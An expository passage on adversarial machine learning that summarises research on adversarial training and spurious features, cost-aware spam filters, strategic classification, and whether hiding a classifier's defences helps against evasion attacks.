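Adversarial training selects features automatically, because the classifier learns to rely on whatever signals the attacks don't destroy. In the numerical model of Tsipras and colleagues, that signal is the one strong feature. But Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can also make a classifier rely more on spurious features, such as the background behind an object.

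They analysed a linear model that predicts a number Y from the inputs X with weights θ. Core features determine Y, and spurious features only correlate with the core ones. The attacker can add any change δ of size up to ε, and the loss under the worst such change is

E[ max over δ of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ] = E[ ( |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖ )² ]

where ⟨X, θ⟩ is the weighted sum of the inputs. The attacker adds ε‖θ‖ to every error, so training has a reason to keep the weights small. How to measure their size, ‖θ‖, depends on how the attacker's limit works.

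Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature in the training data. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each, and its predictions there are the same. If the attacker's change is limited by its straight-line length, the harm it can do is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That is 1 for the single weight and 0.71 for the pair, so using the spurious feature reduces the possible harm by 29%. The attacker has to spread a limited change over more features, as the spammer had to disguise more words when the filter used all ten.

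If the limit applies to each feature separately, as it usually does for pixels, the size is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is 1 in both cases, so the spurious feature gives no advantage. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of one third has the same effect, and training puts all the weight on the spurious feature. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the scale of the spurious features in their linear model.

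They then compared 20 adversarially trained image networks, ten with each kind of limit, with ordinary networks. One test pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from another photograph of the same category or from a random category. Nine of the ten networks trained with the straight-line limit lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than ordinary networks did, as did five of the ten trained with the limit on each pixel. The worst case they single out lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary version.

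In another experiment, they gave CIFAR-10 images a faint red or green tint that partly predicted the category. The stronger the correlation between tint and category, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that a spurious signal can make a network safer against one kind of attacker.

An attacker who knows about the defence can make a kind of change that the adversarial training did not include. Replacing a whole background alters thousands of pixels far beyond any limit in these experiments without changing the object. The background is robust to the small changes used in training, but it is still a proxy feature for an attacker who can replace it. Hardened networks also share weaknesses, so hardening a surrogate in the same way helps an attacker against them. For a spam filter,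 adversarial training can only be as good as its designers' guess about what spammers will do. A filter trained to withstand added words may rely more heavily on words that spammers can replace.

### Classifiers that expect a response

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which both players have costs. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, who gains if the message gets through and so looks for the lowest-cost change that works. Errors have a cost for the filter's operator, and blocking real mail has a much higher cost than letting spam through.

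Their filter starts from naive Bayes and corrects for what spammers do to their messages. When a message x′ arrives, the filter works out which original messages a spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

A message becomes suspicious if it only just passes as legitimate and contains exactly the words a spammer would have added. The test used mail from a linguistics list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

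| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes | Filter that expects the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages in unaltered mail, so the new filter almost completely undid the damage from added words. In those tests, the new filter blocked no legitimate messages and naive Bayes blocked two.

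The correction depends on the spammer behaving exactly as predicted. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both sides know all the relevant costs and that the spammer believes the filter to be ordinary naive Bayes. The filter looks for messages that would be classified as spam again if one of the spammer's changes were undone. A spammer who adds a few more good words than necessary avoids this check, and the filter then classifies the message as naive Bayes would. Spammers working from data alone are likely to do this anyway, because they don't know the threshold and have to add extra words to be safe.

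Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds. The new filter beat naive Bayes in every round, but the players never settled on fixed strategies. Once spammers had used a set of good words, those words became common in spam and stopped being useful. The spammers switched to others, the old words became useful again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) has the designer publish the classifier first and plan for how people will respond. In its example, a school knows that the number of books in a child's home predicts success, and wants to admit children whose homes have more than 50. If a place is worth $1,000 to parents and a book costs $10, parents will buy up to 100 books to get a place. The school therefore announces a threshold of 150. Families with more than 50 books buy what they need,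 and families with fewer find it too expensive. The school admits the same children as it would have if nobody had gamed the rule, though many parents buy books only to qualify.

With many features, the cost of a change may be how much more the new state costs than the old one, as with the books. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable and prove that the designer can then find a nearly optimal classifier efficiently. This classifier scores each input by how costly its features are to acquire, and the designer uses the labelled data only to set the threshold. Features that people can change at little cost therefore have little effect on the score, however well they predict the label. For general costs, no efficient algorithm can find even a good approximation in every case, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists do.

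They tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. They used their judgement to set rough penalties for each change a spammer might make. Removing a web address carried a high penalty because the spam needs it, and adding words carried a tenth of that penalty. Their classifier beat a standard linear one when spammers adapted even slightly, even though they had deliberately given it partly wrong penalties. A hybrid that gave some weight to the standard classifier's score often did better still.

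The school's threshold works because honest families respond to it as well. In the model, everyone knows the classifier and makes an effort to pass it. People who write honest reviews don't study the filter or change their reviews to suit it, so an operator who raises the threshold to offset the spammers' changes will block some of those reviews. The approach fits loan applications and school admissions better than mail filtering.

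### What secrecy adds

Hardt and colleagues reject secrecy as a general defence because information leaks, outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions, and the law sometimes requires disclosure. They accept that some classifiers may still need secrecy. An attacker who has only the training data already lacks the classifier's parameters, so a defender who wants more protection has to hide something else, such as the list of features, the training data or the type of defence.

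Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what an attacker gains from knowing whether the target is hardened. They tested nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers, using both ordinary and hardened surrogates. Against ordinary targets, ordinary surrogates cut accuracy by 49.2 points more than the best hardened surrogate did on CIFAR-10, and by 25.1 points more on ImageNet. Against hardened targets, even the weakest hardened surrogate beat the ordinary ones, by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Attackers therefore do best by matching the defender's choice, and they conclude that concealing this choice can help the defender.

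The figures also suggest that keeping quiet about whether a classifier is hardened doesn't help much. An attacker who wrongly guesses "hardened" loses far more of the attack's effect than one who wrongly guesses "ordinary". The attacker should therefore guess "ordinary" unless the chance that the target is hardened is at least around 90%, or somewhat less with a better hardened surrogate. An operator with an ordinary classifier gains almost nothing from secrecy, because the attacker will usually guess right. An operator with a hardened one saves a few points of accuracy. That can be a large share of the damage, since hardened targets lose little accuracy, and Fenaux and colleagues find that tests using only ordinary surrogates can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. Their surrogates and targets were trained on the same datasets, so these results don't show how much hiding the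 data would help.

The winning defence in the evasion competition ran three detectors that used different features, so an attacker had to get past all of them at once. One detector was monotone, and another matched the known signatures of malware families. The defence also watched for series of queries that looked like someone testing the detector, but this is useless against an attacker who never sends a query. Combining detectors with different features is a better use of secrecy because similar data may reveal one set of signals but not the others.

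Hiding the feature list helps less against spammers than against card thieves who control little beyond the amount and time of a payment. Spammers who don't know which words count can add more words, as Jorgensen and colleagues' padding experiment showed, but these thieves have no similar way to make up for what they don't know.
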